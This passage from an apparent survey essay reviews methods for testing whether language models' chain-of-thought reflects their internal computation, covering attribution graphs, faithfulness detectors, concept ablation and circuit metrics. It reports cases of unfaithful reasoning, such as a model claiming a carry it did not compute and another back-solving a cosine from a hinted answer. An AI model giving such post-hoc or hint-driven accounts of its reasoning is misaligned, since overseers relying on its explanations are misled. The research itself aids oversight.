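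### An addition and a hinted answer

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, using features such as a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other worked out the last digit. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the sum must be 95.

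When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. This derivation is valid, and most readers would find it plausible, but the graph contained no such procedure. Barez and colleagues treat the case as an omission and describe records of this type as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous here, because if the network did not carry a digit, the statement that it did is false. The model also wrote this explanation after giving its answer, so the case is evidence about explanations given on request, not about reasoning a model writes before it answers.

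In the second case, the model did write out its reasoning before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps, including the claim that a cosine was 0.8, and arrived at 4. According to the attribution graph, it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the hinted answer.

A hint test could have shown that the answer depended on the hint and that the reasoning didn't mention it. The graph also shows that the hint affected the answer through the 0.8. An experiment that edited the reasoning might have missed the problem. If someone had changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have answered 3, and the cosine would have looked like a genuine step. The answer did depend on the cosine value, but the model had picked that value to fit the hinted answer.

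### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Two cases cannot show how often written reasoning departs from internal computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied more examples in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote, and summarised each graph in a list of numbers, such as the number of active features and how densely they were linked. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

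The table reports AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The ten baselines used the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its internal activity.

| Steps from | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Correct steps flagged when the graph classifier catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
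| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| School mathematics problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

The graphs contain information that the baselines miss, but the classifier would raise many false alarms on tasks other than arithmetic. What it learned was also specific to each task. After training on arithmetic, it scored only 57.0% on the school problems, below the best baseline.

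These results are correlational, and they concern whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful. Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model's features. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly got 14 for the inner sum but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98 before adding the remaining 7. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

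The interventions are causal evidence that these features contributed to the two errors. They are less direct evidence about the original model, because they were made in a modified version with transcoders replacing the feed-forward layers. The first example also shows why correctness is a poor guide to faithfulness. The multiplication feature was active and the model wrote a multiplication, so the step may have described the computation quite accurately even though it was wrong.

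### Detectors trained on human labels

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure faithfulness itself in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Their method selects a few informative words in each sentence of the reasoning and traces a small attribution graph for them. It then builds two graphs whose nodes are sentences, one from the traced computation and one from a representation of the displayed text. The distance between these two graphs is the unfaithfulness score.

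With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method classified 69% of chains of thought correctly on a set of logic questions and 77–78% on three other sets. The best alternative on each set scored between 57.5% and 73.7%. On the algebra and biology sets, the best alternative was a language model that read only the reasoning, and it scored within eight percentage points of the method.

Shen and colleagues trained the detector on labels from human annotators, who looked for signs such as reasoning that seemed to justify a predetermined answer. The detector learned to make the distance small for chains that annotators had called faithful and large for the others. Its accuracy therefore measures agreement with human judgement, which, as Lyu and colleagues argued, should not decide what is faithful. For example, if annotators had called the model's account of carrying digits faithful, a detector that agreed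 with them would have been wrong but scored higher.

Despite its name, the "external" graph comes from the network's own activity while it processed each sentence, so the method compares two internal measurements rather than comparing a computation with the meaning of a text.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated internal activity at each layer into the words it made the model more likely to produce. Their classifier used how these words changed across layers and over the course of the reasoning. Its balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, averaged 74.9% for Qwen3 and 73.7% for Llama 3.1, against 65.5% and 64.4% for the best baselines. Four of the five question sets came from the same collection of human-labelled examples that Shen and colleagues used, so most of this evidence has the same weakness.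 Both detectors are correlational. They may help choose which chains of thought to examine more closely, but a high score does not identify what the reasoning left out.

### Removing the concepts that two runs share

A causal test has to change the internal computation and observe the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that, like a transcoder, breaks internal activity down into features, which they treat as concepts. Their test has four steps:

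1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record which concepts are active as it gives the answer.
2. The model answers the same question after writing a chain of thought, and they record the active concepts again.
3. They find the concepts that were active in both runs.
4. They remove those concepts from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

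The drop in the answer's probability is Δ*p* = *P*(*y* | *r*) − *P*(*y* | *r*′), where *y* is the answer, *r* is the internal activity in the direct run, and *r*′ is the same activity without the shared concepts. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.80 to 0.25, Δ*p* is 0.55.

The researchers tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer substantially. Removing the same number of random concepts that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. Removing the shared concepts had nearly as much effect as removing the most active concepts in the direct run, although the researchers had not selected the shared concepts for their strength.

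Wang and colleagues also measured how similar the concepts in the two runs were, but similarity was a poor substitute for the intervention. An example with above-median similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median Δ*p*, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The causal measure also varied by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a single score for a model could be misleading.

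A large Δ*p* is causal evidence that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the model has reasoned in writing. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness, but a reader of the reasoning also needs to know whether it mentions those concepts. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours option C. Concepts related to the professor's opinion could be active in both runs, and removing them could make C much less likely. The test would then give a high score to a chain of thought that never mentioned the professor. Wang and colleagues found that the written reasoning left out some concepts that had a causal role.

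They also used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. This avoids confusing faithfulness with the benefit of reasoning, but it leaves out the questions where reasoning changed the answer, where the text is most likely to have mattered.

### Testing a circuit by ablation

An attribution graph needs the same scrutiny as a chain of thought, because it too may omit causes or include things that made no difference. Researchers usually test a circuit, the part of the network that a graph identifies as responsible for some behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used two standard measures. Let *m* be a score for the behaviour, averaged over test inputs, and let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit working alone, *R* everything outside the circuit working alone, and ∅ the model with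 all the relevant parts ablated. Then:

circuit faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

completeness = [*m*(*R*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

Arora and colleagues ablate a neuron by replacing its activity with its average over many inputs. A perfect circuit has a circuit faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't reproduce the behaviour without it.

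One task is to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Suppose the whole model scores "are" 5 points above "is", and the fully ablated model scores it 1 point above. If the circuit alone scores it 4.2 points above, its faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.8. If the rest of the network scores it 1.4 points above, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1.

For Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on this kind of task. Arora and colleagues built circuits from the model's own neurons and ran the final tests on the original model, so they needed no transcoders and had no error terms to account for. They found that these circuits were as small as circuits made from learned features.

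They also tested the links. They took the 1,000 most influential neurons, estimated each neuron's influence on the others, and kept only the strongest links. They then removed from the circuit any neuron left without incoming or outgoing links. With roughly 100,000 links remaining, circuit faithfulness was above 80%, so the estimated links predict fairly well which neurons the original model needs. This is only indirect evidence for individual links, because two graphs with different links could keep the same neurons.

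Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas to check what the parts of a circuit do. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in a different model, using a different kind of feature. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

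This is good causal evidence that the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The sixth group, for the concept of a state, did not change the top answer, so a diagram that gave all six groups equal importance would overstate its role. The tests also do not show what the other 234 neurons contributed.

### Backup pathways and competing circuits

Ablation can fail to reveal a real cause if another part of the network takes over. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the square root of 144. The model might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a method for finding roots, and match the question to similar ones from training, all at once, so blocking one of these routes might not change the answer. Researchers have seen networks compensate in this way after one route was blocked, and they named this the Hydra effect.

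A graph that includes the recalled fact may be right about the ordinary run even if removing that fact leaves the answer at 12, because a backup may produce the answer once the fact is gone. Researchers can test for this by ablating the recalled fact while holding the suspected backup at its original activity. If the completeness measure shows that the rest of the network still achieves 90% of the original score without the circuit, the circuit cannot be the only part capable of the behaviour.

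Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in small networks trained on logical functions, and a later experiment reproduced it with XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of two neurons each, small enough for the experimenters to check every possible circuit. Several circuits with different neurons gave the right output for all four inputs. Choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one, because some had the same number of links arranged differently.

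The experimenters then tried inputs with added noise and inputs far outside the usual range, such as 10 in place of 1. In one version of the network, one circuit did better on the noisy inputs and another did better on the out-of-range inputs. Each circuit reproduced the network's output on the original inputs, but the outputs gave no basis for choosing one as the right explanation.

The two formulas help if the competing circuits have no neurons in common. Each circuit alone would then have a circuit faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, the worst possible score, because the other circuit would still work without it. But if the circuits share a neuron that both need, ablating either circuit disables the other, so both can score perfectly. Researchers would then have to change the unshared neurons one at a time in the intact network, and they might find that the network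 uses both circuits together. In that case, a graph that showed only one circuit would be an incomplete record, no matter how well it reproduced the output.

### Looking for reasons in neurons

Attribution graphs describe causes. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) try instead to describe neurons as reasons, using a mathematical theory in which a reason can favour or oppose a proposition with a certain strength. They list how active a neuron is on each of a set of possible inputs, and call this list the neuron's reasons vector. To interpret a group of neurons, they add the vectors.

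The vector changes the probability of each input. If an input *w* starts with probability *b*(*w*) and the neuron's activity on it is *x*(*w*), the input's new probability is proportional to *b*(*w*) × *e*^*x*(*w*). How strongly the neuron favours a proposition *A* is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of *A*'s new odds to its old odds.

For example, suppose two of four equally likely images show the digit 3. A neuron has activity 2 on those two images and 0 on the others. The odds that the image shows a 3 rise from 1 to *e*², or about 7.4. The neuron therefore favours "this is a 3" with strength 1. If it were active on the other two images instead, the strength would be −1.

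The strength is correlational, since it depends only on when the neuron is active. Hornischer and Leitgeb then tested their interpretations by intervention. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly opposed the correct digit and pushed their activity in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the network's answer every time. Making the network give a particular wrong digit succeeded less often, about 60% of the time for most digits.

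They also asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, whether extracts from film reviews were positive or negative. Changing ten values in the last layer turned a correct "positive" into "negative" in 97.9% of cases and a correct "negative" into "positive" in 98.6%. But the changes were very large, reversing some values and multiplying them by five or seven. With only two possible answers, any change that badly disrupts one makes the other more likely. The last layer is also so close to the output that these values may represent an answer already reached rather than the grounds for it.

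The interventions show that neurons selected by their reasons vectors can affect the answer. They do not establish whether those neurons are the model's reasons in the philosophical sense. A neuron that responded only to snow would strongly favour "this is a wolf" if most of the wolves in the sample stood in snow. Its vector would describe what the neuron's activity indicates, but not that the neuron responds to snow. The vector also does not address Graff's objection that nothing in a network clearly amounts to taking a consideration to favour a decision. Hornischer and Leitgeb present the method as a first step and say that it needs testing on larger models and harder tasks.

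### Whether a short account can be faithful

Barez and colleagues suggest that the design of language models may limit how faithful any chain of thought can be. A network performs many operations at once, and a single group of neurons can represent several things. When a model divides 24 by 3, different parts may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise the multiplication table for 8, and carry out the division. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought, which has to be a sequence of sentences, can capture at most one of many simultaneous pathways. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models.

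The argument conflates the order of the sentences with the order of the events they describe. The words in "The model estimated the size of the sum and separately worked out its last digit" come one after another, but they correctly describe two processes that ran in parallel. That sentence is also no longer than the false account about carrying a digit, so a short faithful explanation was possible in that case, and the model failed to give it.

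Another reply comes from Barez and colleagues' own definition of faithfulness, which requires only a correct simplified causal model that keeps the important causes. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that such a model sometimes exists. About 200 neurons reproduced the choice between "are" and "is", and the step from Dallas to Austin through Texas held up in most of the interventions meant to test it. But these tasks are simple. A medical recommendation might depend on hundreds of small influences that do not fall into a few groups, and a short account would then have to omit a great deal. Researchers can find out only by testing how well the short account predicts the effects of interventions.

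A cause that contributes little to a score can still decide the outcome, so the method for choosing which causes to keep in the graph also matters. Suppose the lending model scores "refuse" at 5.1 and "approve" at 5.0, and the applicant's postcode contributes 0.2 to the "refuse" score. That is about 4% of the score, so a program that keeps only the nodes with 80% of the influence could easily delete it. Without that contribution, "refuse" would score 4.9 and the applicant would get the loan. A graph meant to explain the refusal would therefore have to trace the difference between the two scores.
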